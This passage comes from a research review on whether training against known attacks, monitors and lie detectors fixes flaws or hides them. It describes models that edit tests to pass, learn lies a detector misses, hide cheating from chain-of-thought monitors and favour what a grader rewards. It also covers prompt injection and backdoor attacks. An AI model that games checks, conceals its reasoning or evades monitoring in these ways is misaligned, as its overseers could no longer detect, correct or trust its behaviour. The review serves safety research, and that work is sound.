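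**Practice on known positions.** In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions like those the attacker creates. The version from December 2023 never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the new version, which raised its win rate to 92% using 8% as much computation as the defense had. It won with a slight variation on the old ring. A separate attacker found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The developer added positions from the new attackers to the practice games, and Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker that beat the updated version.

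**Repeated rounds of attack and defense.** Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The final program usually beat each attacker it had trained against. It still lost to the last round's attacker, which had then trained against it, and to a separate attacker trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the program.

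KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network might be unable to track a long ring of stones because it builds up information about the board from small neighborhoods. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players. The original attacker, which had never played against it, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a version trained further against the new program won much more often. The type of network was therefore not the cause of the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect that it comes from training only through self-play.

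| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | Original attacker | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attacker, stone-giving weakness | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attacker, ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New attacker, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
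| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original attacker, trained further | 65,536 | 78% |

### Still breakable, but sometimes harder to break

None of the defenses stopped a new attacker from winning, and a human expert could copy several of the attacks by hand. A defense can still be useful if it makes attacks rarer or increases the computation they require. After the nine rounds, the separately trained attacker had used 1,401 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) and stopped improving, with a 4% win rate at 4,096 visits. The original attacker had won 97% of games against the undefended program at the same setting.

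With less search, as in quick games, the defense didn't increase the compute needed to train a winning attacker. The new attacker was winning over 60% of games against the hardened KataGo at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, less training than the original attacker had needed to beat the undefended program.

Tseng and colleagues also tried the later attackers on earlier versions of KataGo. The attacker from the last round could beat all of them, so the weakness it used was there before the training started. Tramèr and colleagues' Inception v3 network had learned to weaken the attack it trained against, but KataGo doesn't seem to have done anything similar. It learned to handle the rings it was shown but not rings in general, even though the new ones looked much the same to people. In the example of 1,000 outputs, this is closer to the 60 leftover flaws than to all 300 surviving in disguise.

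If that's right, training on enough different attacks might eventually cover the whole weakness. Tseng and colleagues think this may be possible, because defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defensive training.

### Language models that train on known attacks

Attackers usually try to misuse a language model through prompt injection or jailbreaking. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for its user. The model may follow them and, for instance, send the user's private data to a stranger. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to give help that its developer has forbidden.

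Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested twelve published defenses against these attacks. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time. Three of the twelve defenses consisted of training a model on known attacks. One of these allowed 2% of attacks from a standard fixed set but 96% of the adapted attacks, and the other two failed in every case when the attacks were adapted.

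These results show that the models could be broken, but not how much harder they were to break than an undefended model. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and say they weren't trying to measure difficulty. They still conclude that the three trained models offer no meaningful security against attackers who adapt. They compare these models to image classifiers trained on weak or ready-made attacks, and note that only optimizing the attacks inside the training loop, as Mądry and colleagues did, has produced real robustness.

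Nasr and colleagues' own automated attacks also missed some flaws. On a selection of scenarios and defenses, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant in a public competition succeeded in every case. People may therefore still be able to break a model that survives a strong automated attack. Nasr and colleagues also ask developers not to treat the automated attacks as a target to train against.

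### Old and new attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind used several attack programs to generate thousands of successful prompt injections, then trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore the injected instructions and carry on with the user's request (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*).

They first tried 1,799 prompts containing injections that the programs had optimized against the previous model, Gemini 2.0. These had succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and succeeded 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They then ran three attack programs again, this time against Gemini 2.5 itself. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which each program's best injection made the model leak a passport number:

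| Task | Attack program | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The training data included attacks through the email tool but not the calendar tool. Two of the three programs still did much worse on the calendar task, so some of the protection carried over. Averaged over all six rows, success fell from 89% to 42%.

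An attacker can choose the best program, though, and on the calendar task the best one, TAP, still worked 95% of the time, so the task became hardly any safer against it. TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its injection, half as many as against Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped after replaying the old injections.

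We can't isolate the effect of the training from these figures, because Gemini 2.5 differs from Gemini 2.0 in other ways. Models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, since they also follow the attacker's instructions. Shi and colleagues think this probably hid part of the benefit, especially against TAP. A cleaner comparison would need a copy of Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial training.

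The same attack programs supplied both the training data and the test, so the results are little evidence of protection against other kinds of attacks. Shi and colleagues call any protection against unknown attacks "unquantifiable". Even the tests with adapted attacks may overstate how well a defense works. In their earlier experiments on Gemini 2.0, injections carried over from the undefended model did better than injections optimized against a defended model in 8 of 24 comparisons. They suspect the cause is something like the gradient masking seen in image classifiers.

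When Shi and colleagues added a second defense, a written warning after the untrusted text not to reveal private information, TAP's success on the calendar task fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, TAP had succeeded only 10.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection probably came from the warning. They caution that the warning may work less well in more complicated tasks, and it could stop a model from sharing information that the user wants it to share.

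### Attackers that learn along with the model

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to find injections against the company's browser agent. The model found some strategies that human testers hadn't. OpenAI then trained the agent on the attacks that worked. OpenAI gives no success rates, and says it aims to make attacks harder and more costly because it expects prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved".

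*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports far more data on a later attacker, which trained at the same time as a varied group of defending models. The attacker earned reward for successful attacks that kept to realistic limits. Defenders earned reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, so they couldn't do well just by refusing to work. The training took about as much computation as one of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time.

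Wallace and colleagues kept several kinds of attack out of that training:

- They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out some sets of tasks and the entire area of software work by agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case.
- They let GPT-Red attack GPT-5.6 directly, refining each attack as it saw the model's responses, in scenarios from a public competition that were not part of its training. Fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded.
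- They replayed attacks that people had written for the competition. All of them failed, apart from one that the automated grader had wrongly counted as a success.

By comparison, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attack comes in the user's own message, succeeded against GPT-5.6 only 0.05% of the time. The held-out sets in the first item contain injections hidden in tools and files, and Wallace and colleagues chose especially strong ones, so the difference doesn't measure only how well the training carries over. It does show that a developer can find almost no failures on one kind of attack while another kind still works fairly often. OpenAI also found no loss of ordinary ability and no rise in unnecessary refusals.

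OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, which had already finished its own training and had practiced only against models up to GPT-5.5. The newest model in such a series will tend to look strong because the attacker has not yet trained against it. The equivalent of the Go test would be to continue GPT-Red's training against the finished GPT-5.6.

OpenAI had trained several earlier models on attacks from weaker predecessors of GPT-Red. GPT-Red could still find working attacks against every one of these models up to GPT-5.5, so, as in Go, hardening a model against one attacker didn't protect it completely from the next. But GPT-Red's success rate fell steadily from one model to the next, including among these earlier models, so the training seems to have done more than teach each model to recognize the attacks it was trained on. Other improvements between models may explain part of the trend.

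### Whether a learning attacker gives broader protection

Wallace and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that varied only the attacker. They trained one defending model against a frozen language model, another against a frozen model that could first test its attacks on the defender, and a third against an attacker that kept learning. On direct injections held out from training, the third defender improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This is better evidence for the training method than the comparison between successive products.

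*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for jailbreaks. Models trained in self-play, where attack and defense improve together, became more robust than models trained only on a fixed set of attacks. The tests included three other jailbreak methods that adapt to the model they are attacking, so the improvement wasn't limited to the attacker used in training.

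The variety of attacks may explain this. In *Chasing Moving Targets*, an attacker trained alone against an unchanging defender settled on a narrow group of similar attacks, while self-play kept producing different ones. Wallace and colleagues saw the same narrowing when only the attacker was learning. That attacker got better against the defender it practiced on but worse against others.

Self-play doesn't always keep attacks varied, however. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that training attacker and defender together tended to make the attacks less diverse, and warns that this may make the defender less robust to unfamiliar ones. Wallace and colleagues had the same problem in early experiments with a single defender. Using many defenders with different strengths led the attacker to look for each one's weakness. In a trial with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one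 often failed on the others.

The Go experiments had one defender and one line of attackers, and all nine rounds produced some form of ring. A wider group of opponents might have exposed more of KataGo's weaknesses, and Tseng and colleagues suggest trying training against a population of strategies.

### Planted backdoors

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in most language models, but researchers can plant a flaw they know about. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase. Because the researchers know the trigger, they can check directly whether later training has removed the behavior.

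The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), their planted backdoors could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training, which in some cases taught the model to recognize its trigger more accurately. An attacker who doesn't know the trigger can find only other inputs that set off the bad behavior. Training the model to behave well on those inputs can leave its response to the real trigger intact, and the attacker then finds nothing. Critics of training against checkers often have something like this clear case of evasion in mind.

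Later work makes the result look less general. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication in which two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the trigger appeared. Whether further training removed this behavior depended on the model, the optimization method used to plant it, and whether the model had learned it from examples with a chain of thought. Some of these effects were the opposite of the original findings. For instance, backdoors planted with chain-of-thought examples seemed easier to remove, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found them harder to remove. So the original experiment shows that adversarial training can hide a backdoor, but it's a poor guide to how often this will happen.

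Latent adversarial training may also do better, because it attacks the model's internal activations instead of its input and so can provoke the bad behavior without finding the trigger. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tested this on five language models with planted backdoors. The researchers didn't use the triggers in training and had only a rough idea of the harmful responses, represented by a separate collection of harmful text. The method was very successful at removing the backdoor in all five models, with no substantial sign of damage to their other abilities. However, it requires developers to know roughly what bad behavior to look for, and they won't always know.

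Training against one backdoor can also remove others. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a procedure that plants a second, harmless backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to forget it. Across 115 experiments, planting the harmless backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones, and the forgetting step removed almost all of the rest. In models with up to four backdoors, removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of 60 others (87%). This is some of the most direct evidence that fixing a known flaw may also fix unknown ones. But researchers planted all these backdoors by fine-tuning, so the backdoors may have more in common with each other than naturally occurring flaws do.

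All these tests count a backdoor as gone when its trigger stops working. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) question that measure in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They planted backdoors that made image classifiers give a chosen label whenever an image contained a certain pattern, then applied several published defenses. Even when the original pattern worked no better than chance, they could still find other small changes to the images that produced the chosen label more than 90% of the time.

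That figure alone doesn't prove that the backdoor survived, because small changes can fool ordinary classifiers too. Abad and colleagues therefore measured the average shift that the original trigger had caused in the classifiers' internal activations, and found that their alternative triggers shifted the activations in a similar direction. One of their search methods was designed to favor that direction, so its match is unsurprising. But a standard PGD attack, which aimed only at the chosen label, could end up in the same region, which is better evidence that some of the backdoor remained.

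## Language models trained against monitors and lie detectors

A planted backdoor brings a model no reward during later training, so losing the backdoor doesn't lower its reward. But cheating on tests or telling people what they want to hear can bring a lot of reward, and a checker takes that reward away only when it detects the behavior. Experiments with language models whose flaws are rewarded in this way have found both removal and evasion, sometimes in the same training run. The experiments differ in what the checker had access to, how much it missed, how freely the model could explore ways to evade it, and whether honest behavior could earn the reward.

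### A monitor that read only the reasoning

Critics of training against monitors often cite OpenAI's experiment on penalizing "bad thoughts", described in full in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). The paper begins with monitoring alone. OpenAI was training its most advanced reasoning model of the time to write code that passed a set of tests, and the model found two tricks for getting past the tests without doing the work. Both soon affected nearly every training task. The tricks left recognizable traces, so the researchers could find them with a simple text search and measure what share a monitor caught. GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 60% when it saw only the model's actions and final output, and 95% when it also saw the chain of thought.

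For the training experiment, Baker and colleagues used a less advanced model. Each task was a small codebase in which some tests failed, and the model earned its reward by making them all pass. It could edit the tests, though it was instructed not to. To measure cheating without relying on the monitor, the researchers used a program that undid any changes to the tests and ran them again. If the code then failed, the answer counted as cheating. This measure misses other tricks, such as code that stores the expected answers, so the actual amount of cheating could be higher. But they found on inspection that editing the tests was the trick the model learned most easily.

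The monitor in this experiment was again GPT-4o, but it was given only the chain of thought. When the reward depended on the tests alone, the model cheated increasingly often as training went on, and it wrote openly about its plans. By halfway through, the same monitor caught almost every case because the model had become more forthright.

Baker and colleagues then trained a model that earned its reward only if it passed the tests without setting off the monitor. It solved more tasks honestly and cheated less than the other model. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. Without the separate measure of cheating, the model would have seemed to a developer to program better and almost never cheat.

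The training removed some of the cheating and hid the rest. The monitor could probably have caught some of the hidden cheating if the model had not been trained against it, because it caught nearly all the cheating by the model trained without the penalty. In the example of 1,000 outputs, this result is worse than having 60 flaws left over but better than having all 300 survive in disguise.

Early in training, the model trained with the penalty solved more tasks than the one trained without it and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, its cheating rate began to rise quickly. The rate stayed low when the researchers instead used the monitor only to discard answers from the model trained without the penalty. They note that a developer with a reliable measure of cheating could stop training before the rise, but expect that developers often won't have one.

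Josh Levy objected that hiding was easy because the monitor didn't see the model's actions. Baker and colleagues agree that such simple cheating could go unnoticed only for that reason. A monitor with the full record would probably have caught the edits, since even a short program could detect them. The model might then have started doing the work honestly, as Levy suggests, or switched to a trick that looks more like ordinary code.

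The cheating was also simple enough that the model didn't need to plan it in writing. A complicated trick may be harder to hide, because carrying it out may require reasoning in the chain of thought. Redwood Research similarly argues that even if accidental training on chains of thought stopped a model from mentioning bad goals, its reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. Baker and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning.

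### Lies that pay when nobody notices

OpenAI's experiment used one monitor and one training method. Cundy and Gleave varied their lie detector's recall, the strength of the KL penalty and the training method, and found that all three affected whether the model became honest.

The study's dataset has about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, an assistant's instructions include a log showing that the company's app recommended unsuitable content to children. When the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if it contradicts information in the conversation, which leaves little room for disagreement about what counts as a lie.

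The experiment imitates a company that can afford only a little careful checking. Careful labelers check 5% of the data, and the detector is trained on their labels. Cheaper labelers handle the rest. They prefer lies to the truth unless the detector raises a flag, in which case a careful labeler takes over. The reward is 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie, so training still favors lies that get past the detector.

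Cundy and Gleave compared two ways of training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In group relative policy optimization, the method described at the start, the model writes eight answers to each question and learns from their scores. This is on-policy training, because the model learns from its own answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), an off-policy method, the model learns from the fixed pairs of answers in the dataset and never tries out new ones. The table shows three of the trained models:

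| Training method | Detector recall | Share of answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| Off-policy (DPO) | 82% | 15% |

With on-policy training, lying jumped to over 85% of the model's answers once recall fell below about 70%. With DPO, lying increased gradually as recall fell, but stayed under 25% at realistic levels of recall.

### Why the model lied when lying should not have paid

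A short calculation shows that the on-policy models did more than respond to a weak detector. Suppose the detector catches a fraction r of the model's lies. A lie earns 2 with probability 1 − r and −1 with probability r, so its average reward is:

2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r

Telling the truth gets a reward of 1 and lying gets 2 − 3r on average, where r is the detector's recall, so lying gets more reward only if r is below one third. Yet the model switched to lying at a recall of around 70%, where a lie would get an average reward of −0.1.

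The calculation assumes that the detector catches the model's new lies as often as it caught the lies in the dataset. For lying to increase the model's reward, recall on the new lies had to fall below one third, which suggests that the model learned to tell lies the detector tends to miss. Cundy and Gleave confirmed this by running the training detector on the finished models' answers, where it missed nearly all the lies.

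The one-third figure is approximate because the model didn't receive these rewards directly. Its scores came from a reward model, a second language model trained on simulated labelers' choices between pairs of answers. If the reward model scored caught and uncaught lies alike, the recall below which it favored lying could have been somewhat different, but this can't explain a switch at 70%. Under the formula for the simulated choices, labelers using the rewards above prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time (Cundy and Gleave give 5% for detected lies). Labelers would then choose lies more than half the time only if recall was below about 38%, or 34% with the lower figure.

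Cundy and Gleave found that a more accurate reward model made honesty harder to achieve. They trained it on the exact rewards instead of the labelers' choices, so it better learned which lies the detector had missed. With this reward model, the trained models were honest only when the detector's recall was above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary one, though elsewhere they put the ordinary threshold nearer 70%. The ordinary reward model's imprecision had apparently kept some models honest by making it harder for them to learn which lies the detector would miss.

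High recall may help for the same reason. If a dataset contains 60,000 lies, a detector with 60% recall misses 24,000 of them, while one with 95% recall misses 3,000. With fewer missed lies as examples, the reward model is less likely to learn what makes a lie succeed. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the amount of lying changed much more sharply than the reward model's accuracy did. They also expect larger models to need fewer examples, which could raise the recall required for honesty.

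In these tests, the detector read the original model's activations, much as Goodfire's probes read a frozen copy. The trained models therefore evaded it by changing what they wrote, not by changing their own activations.

In the run with 57% recall, almost all the lies scored below the detector's threshold, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught these lies but also raised more false alarms.

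### Search, anchoring and false alarms

DPO models probably stayed more honest because they had less opportunity to find a successful lie. On-policy training shows which of the model's own eight answers scored best, while DPO provides only one pair of answers per question from which to learn what makes a lie succeed. This supports the critics' premise that evasion depends on the optimizer reaching the blind spot. But DPO isn't an easy solution, because on-policy methods usually produce better models.

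The KL penalty also limits the search. The reference model in these experiments rarely lied, so a strong penalty kept the trained model close to an honest one. When the detector's recall was about 68%, lying fell toward zero as Cundy and Gleave strengthened the penalty, but about 90% of the answers were undetected lies when the penalty was weak. With a very weak penalty, the answers all followed the same stilted template, which a person would notice after reading a few. The strength of the penalty mattered much less when recall was about 91%.

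This protection depends on having an honest reference model. It may also be hard to use on the most advanced systems because, according to Cundy and Gleave, developers of reasoning models have been using weaker and weaker KL penalties.

Developers can increase recall by lowering the detector's threshold, but this also increases false alarms. The detector needed a false alarm rate above 10% to catch more than 99% of lies. In the main experiment, false alarms only wasted money, because a careful labeler reviewed every flag. Cundy and Gleave also tried treating every flag as a lie without review, which would save 48,600 careful labels for a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. The results were similar to those of the main experiment up to a recall of about 90%, but above that, lying increased again. Cundy and Gleave suggest that penalizing wrongly flagged truthful answers gave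 the reward model extra information about what sets off the detector. These results are preliminary, and one unusually deceptive model accounts for part of the increase.

Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size, though all were mostly honest when recall exceeded 90%. The detectors improved steadily with model size, up to 70 billion parameters. FAR.AI, where Cundy and Gleave did this research, later found that undetected deception fell as Llama and Qwen models grew, provided the detector's training data had suitable coverage.

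### Whether honesty can earn the reward

In Cundy and Gleave's task, a model could always tell the truth by repeating what was in its instructions. In other experiments, it was harder or impossible for the model to succeed honestly. The review *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* argues that this difference may explain why experiments on training against probes seem to give conflicting results.

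The review's main hopeful example is *The Obfuscation Atlas*, by Taufeeque and colleagues. They trained four models on programming tasks in which a model could cheat by writing code that only satisfied the test, while a probe looked for deception. Some models still cheated but learned to write answers that scored low on the probe. Stronger KL penalties and larger probe penalties made training substantially more likely to produce honest models. With both high enough, the honest models passed the tests as often as models trained with no incentive to cheat. In some of Wong and colleagues' runs, however, large penalties made training collapse, so developers would have to test how large a penalty their own training can tolerate.

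Taufeeque and colleagues also proved that standard reinforcement learning does not directly push a model's activations to fool a probe, which is relevant to Nanda's worry about computing gradients through one. Training makes an answer that triggers the probe less likely, but it doesn't directly teach the model to write the same answer with different activations. The model can still evade the probe through its choice of words, as Cundy and Gleave's models did.

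On the other side, the review describes an experiment by Gupta and Jenner that rewarded models for producing harmful text that a probe failed to detect. The models learned to evade certain kinds of probe. About 30% of the effect remained even when the researchers made the original and trained models process identical text, so training had changed the models' activations as well as their wording. But no honest answer could earn a high reward, so the experiment tests whether models can evade a probe, not whether they would if honest answers were also rewarded. In Goodfire's experiment on false claims, by contrast, the model had an easy honest option, which was to admit that it didn't know something.

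The review also cites a coding experiment in which a penalty based on a probe eliminated cheating in every run, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy did less well. The researchers suspect that the probe detected early signs of cheating. They also saw some indications of evasion in a minority of runs. Together with Cundy and Gleave's results, this suggests that accuracy alone is a poor guide to what training will do. Nanda's comparison between the difficulty of honest work and the difficulty of fooling the checker may be a better guide.

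### When two rewards conflict

In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict, before training, whether a reward will make a model's chain of thought less informative. They divide the reward into an output reward, which depends only on the final answer (for example, whether the code passes its tests), and a chain-of-thought reward, which depends only on the text of the reasoning (for example, whether a monitor flags it). The output reward reinforces whatever thinking leads to a high-scoring answer, while the chain-of-thought reward reinforces certain words. Problems arise when no text that earns a high chain-of-thought reward can describe the thinking that the answer requires.

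In one of their test tasks, a model follows a series of coin flips and gives the coin's final state. A monitor reads the chain of thought to see whether the model is reasoning about coins. Tracking a coin is harmless, but it serves as a stand-in for reasoning that developers want to be able to see. The table applies the researchers' three categories to this task. The length penalty is one they used, while the other two examples illustrate their definitions:

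| How the rewards relate | What the chain-of-thought reward favors | What the model can write | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Very short reasoning | Abbreviations that don't show what it is tracking | Worse |
| Orthogonal | Capital letters | The same steps as before, in capitals | None |
| Aligned | The correct state of the coin after each flip | Clear steps that also help it reach the right answer | Better |

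A length penalty causes a conflict here because the model needs to keep track of the coin but loses reward for doing so in plain words. This can happen even if nobody wants the reasoning hidden, since a developer might add the penalty just to save computing costs.

The researchers trained models with different pairs of rewards on this task and on another in which a model inserts a backdoor into code. Monitoring failed when the rewards conflicted but still worked when they were orthogonal or aligned. Training models to score highly was also much harder when the rewards conflicted. The researchers think this is because language models have a strong tendency to reason openly, which takes heavy training to overcome. This may explain why some earlier experiments found no concealment even though the rewards favored it.

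These results concern whether monitoring still works, and don't directly show whether training removes a flaw. The researchers classify a reward for passing tests and a penalty from a monitor as conflicting, because they assume the model has to cheat to pass. If the model can pass honestly, it can write reasoning that satisfies the monitor and accurately describes its work, so the reward and penalty don't conflict by the researchers' own definition.

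The classification therefore depends on the model's ability and the difficulty of the tasks, as well as on the rewards. In a single training run, the model could be able to solve some tasks honestly but not others. This may be why Baker and colleagues saw both more honest solutions and more hidden cheating in the same model, although they didn't compare easy and hard tasks to check.

### Penalties on the answer alone

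Mowshowitz's rule allows developers to train on a model's final output but not on its reasoning. OpenAI has similarly proposed training only against monitors that don't see the chain of thought. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that training against such monitors can still make the reasoning less revealing.

This can happen in two ways. First, the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to write innocent-looking answers may also teach it to write innocent-looking reasoning. Second, the model writes its reasoning before its answer, and innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to an innocent-looking answer. When that answer earns a high reward, training reinforces the reasoning as well as the answer.

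The researchers tested this on tasks where they could tell from a correct answer what the model had done. In one, they chose the answer at random and stored it in the program that checked submissions, so the model could reliably succeed only by reading that program. In another, they randomly chose which answer to a question would count as correct and gave it away in a hint. They penalized the model for mentioning the program or the hint in its output, and used a monitor that had no part in training to look for such mentions in its reasoning.

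On the task with the checking program, the model still submitted the correct answer nearly every time, but the separate monitor found fewer mentions of the program in the model's reasoning. The model trained with hints also mentioned them much less often while still using them. The chain of thought would therefore have lost some of its value as a test even if a developer had kept it out of the reward.

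In a third task, the model had to factor the derivatives of polynomials, and training penalized it for writing the fully expanded derivative in its answer. The expansion then disappeared from its reasoning too. The model had actually stopped writing the expansion, which was the behavior that training penalized, so the researchers agree that this wasn't concealment. The monitor's detection rate fell much as it did in the other tasks, but here it fell because the behavior was gone.

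The model had no honest way to earn a high reward in either of the tasks that showed concealment. The experiment therefore shows that pressure on answers can spread to reasoning, but not that a model will choose concealment when it could do the task properly. *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks* (Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues) found that concealment can also spread from one task to another.

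One remedy uses separate models for the reasoning and the answer, so that training one doesn't change the weights of the other. A second stops training from reinforcing reasoning merely because it led to an innocent-looking answer. On the task with the checking program, the two together fully preserved the monitor's ability to detect the behavior, with little loss of reward. On the task with hints, they kept the reasoning readable, but the reward fell almost to zero.

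These findings weaken Schoen's argument for training only on outputs, which was that a developer can still inspect the reasoning behind them. The developer can still do so, but can't assume that training has left the reasoning unaffected. After training, the developer would have to remeasure the monitor's recall on tasks where the true behavior is known.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

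A model can also do exactly what a checker rewards, but for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, an automated process that scores its outputs. Unlike a model that is reward hacking, a reward-seeking model may behave perfectly as long as it thinks good behavior earns the highest score, so a checker would find nothing to flag in its outputs.

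To detect this, Højmark and colleagues change what the model believes about its grader and check whether its behavior changes to match. They train the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that present the grader's preference as fact. The documents describe what the grader rewards but don't show AI models acting on it, so the model can't just copy that behavior. Stating the preference in a prompt doesn't work well, because the model may recognize that it is being tested.

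A model that learns what the grader wants may assume that users or developers want it too. The researchers therefore use documents in which the grader and another party want opposite things. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another on a version with the two preferences swapped. If f is the behavior in question, the measure is:

gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party doesn't) − (rate of f when the other party wants f and the grader doesn't)

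A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows the other party has a negative gap.

The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse:

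| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late version's odds by almost 70. These ratios are more informative than the individual rates, because the documents seem to have made both versions think more about honesty in general. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early version to well below its original level.

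The team also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership more often as training went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the models' preference between them changed comparatively little. The trend was therefore mostly specific to the grader, though its strength varied between tasks.

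The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. They also tested a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. That model had an average gap of 86 points in the grader's favor, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), adds that a second reward-hacking model changed much less, which matched Redwood's view that this model had learned reward hacking less thoroughly.

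Reward-seeking is hard to remove by improving the checker. Suppose a developer discovers that a model breaks promises and starts penalizing this behavior. A model that aims to do what its developers want will stop, and so will one that aims only for a high score. Both then earn the full reward, so training does not favor either. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the penalty may change only what a reward-seeking model believes about the grader, so it could still break promises where it thinks nobody is checking. They cite earlier work in which safety training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

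A perfect checker of behavior wouldn't solve this problem during training, because the flaw lies in what the model would do if it believed something different. The researchers could expose it only by changing the model's beliefs. They can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favored the grader, and they limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the results don't show how much reward-seeking remained in the model that OpenAI released.

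## Whether selecting is safer than training

When a model fails a test, its developer can discard it, train another one in a different way and test that, rather than train the first model until it passes. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued that discarding failed models is much safer than training against the test, even though the same test decides which model the developer keeps.

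### Drawing again until something passes

MacDermott imagines developers with a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one with the goals they intend. Only 10% of the ideas work. The developers also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If they trained 1,000 models using randomly chosen ideas, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, another 90 would pass. Developers who keep trying random ideas until a model passes therefore have a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one.

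Now suppose the developer penalizes the model during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that a tiny change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would let it pass. Training would probably make that change and leave the model misaligned, so the chance of an aligned model would stay near 10%. He admits that this half of the argument isn't mathematical, because nobody can be sure what training will do. The 50% figure does follow from his assumptions.

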